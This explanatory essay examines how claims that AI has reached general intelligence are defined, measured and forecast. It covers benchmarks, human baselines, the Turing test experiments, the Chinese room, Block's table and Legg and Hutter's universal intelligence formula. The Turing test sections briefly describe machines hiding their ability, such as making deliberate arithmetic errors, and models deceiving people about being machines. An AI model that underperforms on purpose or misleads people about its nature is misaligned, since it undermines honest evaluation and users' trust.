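# What "intelligence" means in claims that AI produces it, and how those claims are measured and forecast

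## What a claim that machines produce intelligence contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people do with their minds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, as opposed to a program that does one thing well. People have long disagreed about whether any machine has that ability or soon will, and much of their disagreement comes from using the word "intelligence" in different senses.

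The dispute resumed on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold.

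OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the new model with that definition. Brockman did not use it. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that at the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the announcement, he said that people have their own definitions, and that somewhere between the previous model and the next one "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". Read literally, that is a prediction about what people will say and only indirectly a claim about a machine.

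Huang's declaration was his second of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). In March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and on an earnings call he had described the milestone as senseless, since AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. It is unclear what "general" means if AGI can arrive for only certain tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, as Fortune (2026) reports. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips. That doesn't make his claim false, but it is a good reason to ask him what would count against it.

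### The four parts

A claim that machines produce intelligence needs four parts before anyone can check it. The first is a definition of intelligence, which the claimant makes before choosing any test. The second is an operationalisation, a procedure that turns the definition into something measurable. The third is a threshold, the score or level at which the claimant says a system satisfies the definition. The fourth is the evidence, which is what the system did when someone ran the procedure.

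A diagnosis of fever has the same four parts. Fever is a body temperature above the normal range (definition), and a thermometer under the tongue measures it (operationalisation). One doctor draws the line at 38 degrees (threshold) and the thermometer reads 37.8 (evidence), so that doctor doesn't diagnose a fever. A colleague who draws the line at 37.5 does. Both are right about the patient's temperature, so taking it again won't settle their disagreement.

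Claims about AI can have all four parts. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, makes such a claim in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which is about a later model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. For the post, he defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He then gave the model hard jobs in different domains, such as turning a small USB keyboard into a game console and launching a business, and judged the results against what an expert would do. He concluded "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. The measurement is weak, because one person judged a handful of tasks and no experts did the same jobs for comparison. But a reader can see exactly where to object. Mollick himself says that his definition leaves out the physical world and most actual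 jobs.

Unless the parts of a claim are spelled out, people who agree about what a system did can keep disagreeing about whether it is intelligent, each thinking the other has missed something. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed several researchers who disagree in this way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of tasks they hadn't been directly trained for. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI well before the companies took up the term, says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better. Bach could accept everything Agüera y Arcas reports about the models and still disagree, because they define intelligence differently. Another impressive result wouldn't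 change either man's view unless it was about learning.

People can also disagree about the threshold. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage once listed ten varied tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus counts one or two that Astra can do, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accepts that Astra is AGI but objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level.

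In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still could not fully drive a car, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. LeCun's objection would stand even if the proof were checked and accepted.

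### How the words moved

Claims that machines produce intelligence are hard to interpret partly because their terms have changed meaning. The term "artificial intelligence" goes back to an August 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer study at Dartmouth College. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* reproduces the proposal's central conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". The proposal mentions machines using language, forming abstractions, solving problems then reserved for humans, and improving themselves. It sets no threshold, and the verb "simulate" leaves open whether a machine that simulates intelligence has it.

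*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and published in 2007, describes AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. Unlike Gubrud's definition, which uses the human brain as its standard, the 2007 description sets no human standard and emphasizes learning, so a system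 could satisfy it without being very intelligent.

Since then the term "AGI" has come to mean something more demanding. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you "a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines, and that he and the other pioneers expected machines to pass the human level eventually, because that level is "an arbitrary point". In that usage, superhuman ability would come after AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's charter combines the two by defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most valuable work. Musser notes that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several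 years ago. People who disagree in 2026 about whether AGI has just arrived or is nowhere near may be using definitions from different decades.

### What intelligence is not

People mistake four other things for intelligence. Skill at one task is the easiest to rule out, because a calculator has it and hardly anyone calls a calculator intelligent. It is harder to say how many skills, and how varied, would amount to intelligence.

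It is harder to decide whether knowledge should count as intelligence. A student who has memorised last year's answers may do very well in this year's exam if the questions are the same, but the examiner will learn little about how the student thinks. This worry applies especially to language models, which have taken in more text than any person could read. Still, excluding knowledge altogether would go too far. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind count knowledge of the world as part of memory, and memory as one of ten faculties that matter for intelligence. Bach thinks that a system that needs the whole internet to reach a given level shows less intelligence than one that reaches it with little data.

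Consciousness, or having experiences, is separate from intelligence in the five senses discussed here, which all concern what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues say that their list of faculties covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. The list includes metacognition, but they define it as a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking, which researchers can test without settling whether the system feels anything. Showing that a machine is intelligent in one of these senses therefore does not show that it is conscious, and doubting that it is conscious is not in itself a reason to doubt its intelligence.

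Usefulness depends on more than ability. Burnell and colleagues point out that a program that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both book the right flight. It also matters how readily a system takes risks and how well it suits the work a particular firm needs done. For this reason they want tests on real workflows alongside the tests of mental ability. Goertzel says Astra does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. That speed makes Astra very useful as a tool but does little to settle whether it is intelligent.

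Claims that machines produce intelligence also differ in whether they attribute an ability to the machine ("the machine is intelligent") or describe its product ("the machine puts out what used to require intelligence"). Textbooks have tended to define AI by the product. Rapaport's collection includes Nils Nilsson's 1971 definition of AI as building machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and James Slagle's, from the same year, as trying to get machines to exhibit behaviour that we call intelligent when we see it in people. Inferring ability from the product is fairly safe with people, since a person who can multiply long numbers or play strong chess usually does it by thinking. A machine may produce the same result in another way. Calculators do this with arithmetic, so people stopped treating it as a sign of intelligence in machines, though they still treat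 it as one in children.

Critics of AI can abuse this. Another entry in the collection, which Donald Michie credits to B. Raphael, describes AI as a collective name for the problems that we don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport adds that once we know how to solve a problem, it is no longer AI. No machine could ever qualify under that rule. A sceptic who says that a machine produced its output in the wrong way should therefore explain what the right way would be and how a test could tell the two apart.

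### The vocabulary of measurement

Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Researchers can tell little about human-level ability from a score without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group can determine whether a system counts as human-level. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. Mollick compares machines with experts. A system could easily beat the median adult but lose to most experts, in which case it would meet the first standard and fail the second.

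The harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with gains that come from its tools to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, tools included, because that is what people will use, and because companies often don't disclose enough for anyone to separate the parts.

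Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A reasoning test has little construct validity if a system can pass it by recall. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data, often reduces construct validity, so Burnell and colleagues ask for private tests that no system has seen. Saturation is the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems. The AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6 per cent for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher. A saturated benchmark is evidence that systems have fully mastered an ability only to the extent that the benchmark has construct validity. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 has itself warned that saturating its benchmark would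 not prove AGI.

### Four candidates, five meanings

One can see how much the definition of "intelligence" matters, even without scores, by judging a pocket calculator, a chess program, a language model and a ten-year-old child by each of the word's five main meanings.

| Meaning | Calculator | Chess program | Language model | Child of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in conversation | No | No | Often | Yes |
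| Reaching goals in many environments | No | No, superb in one | Many, if text or a computer gives access | Yes, modestly |
| Learning new skills efficiently | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Having the range of human mental abilities | No | No | Unevenly | Yes, many still immature |
| Doing or selling valuable work | One kind | Very little | Many kinds | Hardly any |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, chess programs that taught themselves the game arguably learned, but they needed far more games than a child could ever play, and they learned only chess. People argue about the language model because it is the only candidate whose verdict is partial or contested on nearly every criterion.

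Nobody doubts that a ten-year-old has general intelligence, and LeCun uses an eight-year-old as the standard that robots have yet to reach. Yet the ten-year-old does badly on the last row, where even the calculator gets some credit because firms used to pay clerks to do its sums. If the test requires "most" valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does, the calculator fails, but so does the child. A defender of the charter can reply that OpenAI was setting a milestone for machines, not offering a theory of human intelligence. That seems fair, but then the milestone is about work, and anyone who concludes that a machine is intelligent because it does most of the work still has to justify that inference.

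## Intelligence as behaviour that passes for human

The oldest of the five meanings comes from Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but abandoned it on the first page because answering it required defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the definitions followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he thought absurd. Instead of defining intelligence, he proposed a way to test for it, which he called the imitation game and most people now call the Turing test.

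### Turing's game

In Turing's game, an interrogator first exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Researchers usually run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

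Typing prevents the machine's body from affecting the result, while the questions can cover almost any mental activity. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. His imagined respondent declines to write the sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets an answer that is off by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

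Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way quite unlike ours and fail for that reason, so a failure would prove little. He wanted a pass to count as evidence of thinking, and he defended this in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by that standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and examiners use an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. If a machine could defend the wording of its sonnet under that kind of questioning, Turing saw no good reason to credit the student with understanding but not the machine. He set no pass mark beyond the comparison with the man. The figure of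 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes, which people sometimes quote as the pass mark, comes from his forecast for the end of the twentieth century.

### What happened when people played it

In an early online version of the Turing test, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people (Jones and Bergen, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a controlled version closer to Turing's, in which the interrogator compares a person and a machine directly. The journal version of that paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer replication.

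The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI witness on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The results cover 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

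The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and substitutes phrases. The researchers used two prompts for the language models. In the bare prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

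Percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human:

| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1, bare | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, bare | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
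| GPT-4o, bare | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

If interrogators can't tell the machine from the person, they should choose the machine as the human about half the time. They would also do so if they weren't trying. Including ELIZA guards against this problem, because interrogators usually caught it, which shows that the game could detect a poor imitation. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than the real person.

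Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Conversations were nearly three times as long, but interrogators still did no better than chance against either language model, though GPT-5's lead over real people was only marginally significant. The result therefore doesn't depend on the five-minute limit. Expert interrogators with more time and a financial incentive might still do better, and the researchers suggest testing longer games, expertise and incentives.

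The result depends on who or what does the judging. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right 55 per cent of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine text, was right 89 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right 78 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 59 when the machine witness had a persona. Some of the software's advantage may come from exposure to text by the older models during training. Even so, the transcripts contained signs of machine authorship that most people missed.

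Machines do worse in other variants of the test. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and listeners judged the best system to be human in 37.8 per cent of English trials, compared with 86.7 per cent for human speakers. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed participants group discussions like those on social media, and participants identified the human ones 61 per cent of the time.

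### What the interrogators were measuring

GPT-4o with the bare prompt did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o is far ahead on nearly any other measure of ability, since it can write working programs and ELIZA can do little except rephrase users' remarks back to them. A test of intelligence that ranks them equally has a problem with construct validity. The effect of the persona is also evidence of this problem, because GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received instructions about character and slang, and it is hard to believe that its intelligence doubled too.

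The interrogators' behaviour helps to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had expected them to, in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned style, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Judging a witness human because it didn't know something was one of the more reliable methods, so to pass as human, a model with extensive knowledge has to avoid displaying it. Turing's imaginary witness did this by adding slowly and incorrectly.

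Jones and Bergen don't think the models won by simple tricks alone. They argue that any machine needs some kind of instructions, and that winning requires seeming more human than a real person, which takes more than avoiding obvious blunders. This is a fair defence of the result as imitation, but it doesn't show that the imitation required much intelligence. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as the models if someone had told them to play a slangy 19-year-old. Bergen adds, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear humanlike but seem less able to work out for themselves how to do so. He and Jones conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

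### The Chinese room

Two philosophers have argued, for different reasons, that even passing a far better test, with the best interrogators and no time limit, would not be enough to show that a machine is intelligent.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, considers a program from Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories. Given a story in which a customer's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, it could answer that he hadn't eaten it, though the story never said so. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story, a position Searle calls "strong AI". He doesn't object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, he imagines sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to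 pass back answers.

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could run the program by hand, matching symbols purely by their shapes.
3. His answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
4. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
5. So neither running a program nor giving the right answers is enough for understanding.

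In Searle's thought experiment, people also pass him questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers seem equally good, but he understands only one of them. If that is right, a test based only on answers can't show whether whoever gives them understands them.

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this matters. They hold that he is one component, like part of a brain, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone replies that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed in his head, Searle says the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and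 the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But his answer to it assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no process inside him can, and that assumption needs an argument. A man who had memorised a chess program written in a code he couldn't read might beat a strong player by post without knowing that he was playing chess, and it would be odd to conclude that no chess was being played. Searle can reply that playing chess, unlike understanding, requires only the right moves. Each side is then relying on the view of understanding it started with. The thought experiment shows that it isn't obvious that the right program understands, but it doesn't rule out the systems reply.

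### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that does no thinking because someone has done it all beforehand. His argument concerns intelligence rather than understanding, and it does not appeal to what it is like to sit inside the machine.

1. In a typed conversation of limited length there are only finitely many things that the two sides could type.
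2. So a team of programmers with unlimited time could list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A machine could store the list, look up a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and print the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything.
4. The machine would have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.
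5. So the capacity to give sensible replies is not the same thing as intelligence. It matters how the machine produces them.

Turing had considered a small version of Block's machine, containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on at suitable moments. He thought sustained questioning would rule it out, but Block's machine has a recording ready for every question.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. In the fifteen-minute games, each interrogator typed about eleven messages to each witness. Suppose there were only a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, which is surely too few when a message can run to 300 characters. The table would need a million to the eleventh power, or 10⁶⁶, entries, and the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Anything that fits inside a computer and holds a good conversation must therefore work out at least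 some of its replies.

Block anticipated this reply. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a definition fails if something could conceivably meet it without being intelligent. He seems right. But the reply from size shows that good conversation can still be evidence of intelligence, because the table of conversations that would make it worthless as evidence could not physically exist. The strength of the evidence depends on what other shortcuts are available. ELIZA is a tiny program with no such table, and interrogators still took it for the human in 23 per cent of games.

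Block's conclusion is also narrower than Searle's. Block objects to one way of producing the answers, so his objection would not apply to a computer that reasoned its way to them, whereas Searle's would apply to any program, however it worked.

### Simulation and the real thing

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some people think language models have passed for human and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed but are not intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

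The philosopher Edward Feser is among those who think that passing the Turing test is irrelevant to whether a machine is intelligent. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, answers an essay in *Nature* that claimed AI does have it. He writes that the test concerns what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, when we want to know what would make it intelligent. A prospector who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show that he hasn't dug up pyrite. Feser takes intelligence to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers do none of this, because their operations respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data can only improve the imitation. He compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, we know the performer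 isn't doing real magic because we know what sort of methods he uses.

The comparison works for conjurors because everyone agrees that sleight of hand can't amount to magic. Nobody has a comparable account of how a brain grasps a meaning. Neurons also respond to physical properties, such as voltages and chemicals, so Feser's argument would count against brains as well unless human thought involves something more than the brain. Feser thinks it does, because he considers the human intellect immaterial. But he gives readers who don't share that belief little reason to think that brains can grasp meanings and computers can't.

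"Simulation" is also ambiguous, because simulating something sometimes reproduces it and sometimes doesn't. A machine that simulates addition gets the right sum, which for most purposes is addition, but a simulated storm produces no rain. People who use "intelligence" to mean an ability will think it resembles addition, while those who use it to mean a grasp of meaning may think it resembles the storm. Feser thinks even a calculator only mimics. In the comments under his essay, a reader asked what specific behaviour, if any, computers would never produce because they lack intelligence. Another replied that this missed the point, which was whether the machine understands what it does, and that would mean no test result could count as evidence either way.

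Block's argument requires defenders of behavioural evidence to give up the idea that intelligence simply is behaviour, but they can still treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the *Nature* essay's argument that no single test is definitive but evidence accumulates, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. This extends Turing's polite convention to machines. Its weakness is that we know a good deal about people before they speak. A stranger who talks sensibly has a brain like ours and learnt to talk roughly as we did, so a few sentences are enough. The same sentences from a language model are weaker evidence, because it has read an enormous number of conversations. That is a reason to ask for more evidence from machines, and more varied evidence, but not to ignore how they behave.

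### What a pass supports

Jones and Bergen found that ordinary people, in typed conversations of five to fifteen minutes, did no better than chance at telling certain language models from a person when the models had suitable instructions. This suggests that such a model could stand in for a person in a short exchange without the other party noticing. It doesn't show that the model is indistinguishable from a person, since GPTZero distinguished most of the transcripts, and it doesn't show on its own that the model thinks.

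The test has further drawbacks as a measure of progress. A machine's score can change while the machine stays the same, because people's expectations of machines change. The test also rewards a model for concealing what it can do, for example by pretending to be bad at arithmetic, so it is of no use to a researcher who wants to know how well a system reasons. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, AI researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, though its focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI. Jones and Bergen still see a use for it as a direct measure of how well a model can deceive people about what it is, which matters for fraud and misinformation whether or not the model is intelligent.

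## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

The Turing test can only compare a machine with a person. It can't rank a dog against a chess program, and being much more able than people doesn't improve a machine's result. Other researchers avoid both problems by defining intelligence as success at reaching goals, whoever or whatever is pursuing them.

### From seventy definitions to one sentence

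*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. (Shane Legg had suggested the term AGI six years earlier.) The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Lewis Terman called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", the psychologist Edwin Boring said it is whatever intelligence tests measure, and the AI researcher Roger Schank said it means getting better over time.

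Many of the entries nevertheless treat intelligence as something an individual has in dealing with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the individual adapts to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these three features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts.

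The definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or understanding, though dictionaries often do. Legg and Hutter say these abilities are implicit, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. This makes them means to success rather than parts of intelligence itself. Feser, who takes intelligence to be the grasp of concepts, would reject the definition for that reason. The definition's advantages are that it applies to anything that acts and that it can be stated mathematically.

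### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did so with a measure that gives any agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π), summed over all environments μ

The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to return an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing is the environment and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

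V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent collects in the environment, on average. This total depends on how much early rewards count relative to late ones. If one agent quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per round and another explores for 80 rounds before finding a way to earn 1.0, the first is far ahead after 100 rounds but behind after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how fast its own rewards run out.

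K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly needs a program about as long as the string itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth.

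There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be given equal weight and still be added up. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial that continues with 58 fits the four numbers equally well, but expecting 58 would seem odd. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will score better on average.

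The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward does better, and one that also looks two steps ahead does better still, because it will climb a playground slide for the ride down. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, ranks below even the agent that only keeps a table, because it does nothing useful outside chess. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

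### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets a perfect score in the first and zero in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Original weight | Weight after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
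| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **Specialist's score** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **Generalist's score** | | | **0.475** | **0.5125** |

With the original weights, the specialist narrowly wins because the only task it can do is the simplest. If we swap the complexities of the first and third environments, the generalist scores more than four times as much as the specialist, even though each agent still earns what it did before in every environment.

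The swap is legitimate even though the environments haven't changed, because an environment's complexity depends on the computer used to measure it. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment on that computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The same environment may need a long program on one machine and a short program on another. If someone designs a reference machine with the rules of chess built in, so that a one-bit program describes the game, chess has a weight of one half and Deep Blue gets a very high score.

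A theorem limits the effect of switching machines, but not enough to solve the problem. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so switching changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters when measuring the complexity of very long strings. In the formula for Υ, however, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and environments with short programs get most of the total weight. A difference of 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the example, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

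Jan Leike and Hutter himself pressed this objection in 2015. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. They suggest allowing only simple machines, and expect switching between two of these to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. They may be right, but this is a conjecture. They also admit that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine. That admission is hard to reconcile with their claim, in the same paper, that the measure depends on no subjective criteria.

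The objection doesn't apply when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has some positive weight, so that agent will score higher on any reference machine. The ranking can reverse only if each agent does better than the other in some environment. That is usual in disputes about AI, where a model proves theorems that most people couldn't follow and a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours.

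*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weighting itself. It endorses tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. Finding the perfect reference machine won't help someone who doesn't accept that simple environments deserve more weight.

### Computation and reward

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because nobody can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest, we must rule out every shorter one, and some of those may run forever without our being able to tell that they will. Legg and Hutter answer that they are offering a definition, which needn't come with a practical test. They compare it with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity. We can't check for every regularity, so we run a batch of statistical tests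 and accept that they may miss some. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

This seems a good answer to the charge that the definition is wrong, but it leaves the definition without an operationalisation or a threshold. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale. Much of the human brain deals with input from human senses, and they wonder whether a person would do well in arbitrary environments compared with some learning algorithms. So nobody can use Υ to show that a machine has reached the human level.

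Critics also object that the measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. In the formal set-up, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent computes, whether that takes a second or a billion years. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the person. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence an agent achieves for the computing it uses, as a separate quantity.

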